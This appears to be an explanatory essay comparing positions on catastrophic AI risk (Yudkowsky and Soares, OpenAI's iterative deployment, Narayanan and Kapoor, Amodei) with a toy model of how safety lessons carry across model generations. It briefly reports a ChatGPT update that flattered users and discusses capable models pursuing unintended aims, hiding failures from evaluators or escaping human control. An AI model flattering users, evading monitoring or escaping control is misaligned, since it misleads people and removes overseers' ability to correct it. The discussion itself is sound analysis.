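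Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a series of small decisions would fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train models without understanding what happens inside them, so an AI far more capable than people would probably pursue aims nobody intended. Developers can experiment on models too weak to overpower anyone, but their methods must then work on the first model that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. They want governments to ban the development of such systems worldwide.

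OpenAI described a nearly opposite approach, iterative deployment, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected very capable AI to arrive at a single moment, but it now expected a series of systems, each of which would help people make the next one safe. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had not tested for this before release, and it added tests for it afterwards.

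The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a critical moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. They would invest in resilience, which helps whatever the source of the harm, through measures such as better defences against cyberattacks and better incident reporting. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

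Much of this dispute is about how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Suppose that, without any learning, safety methods would have a 50% chance of failing on the first model able to cause a catastrophe. If each earlier generation of models lets developers remove a fraction *r* of the remaining chance, then after *n* generations the chance of failure is

0.5 × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

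With five generations and an *r* of 30%, the chance falls to about 8%, but with an *r* of 5% it falls only to about 39%. OpenAI's approach assumes something like the higher value, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the lower one. If capabilities grew so quickly that only two generations came before the dangerous model, even an *r* of 30% would leave a chance of about 25%. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who believes in learning by deployment may still want to slow down.

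The incidents of 2026 give iterative deployment some support, because people survived the errors and corrected several faults. They are weaker evidence that *r* is high, because the September incident followed the August corrections and OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If that continues, developers will learn less from each generation than from the one before.

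Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly. But AI companies can use their newest models in their own research immediately, and this is the use that Amodei's waiting period is meant to delay. Resilience also cannot help with a failure that nobody survives, as Wildavsky acknowledged in his defence of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a forecast about systems that do not exist, and no experiment on present models can confirm it. A ban would not end the need for management, because governments would have to monitor computer chips and data centres for as long as people knew how to train the models, much as inspectors would have to monitor reactors after nuclear disarmament.

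Amodei takes a position between these. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and that developers can make the risk very small but never zero. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this view assumes good operations and moderate caution will be enough. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but does not expect them to do the same for superintelligence.

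Even solving alignment might not end the hazard. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On this view, aligned systems would still need safeguards, just as laboratory samples of a pathogen still need guarding after an effective vaccine exists.

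Developers could test part of the disagreement. Before training a stronger model, a developer could publish a list of the safeguards it expects to keep working, with a probability for each, and let outside evaluators compare the list with the results. Repeated accurate predictions would suggest that lessons carry over, at least among models too weak to hide their failures from the evaluators.
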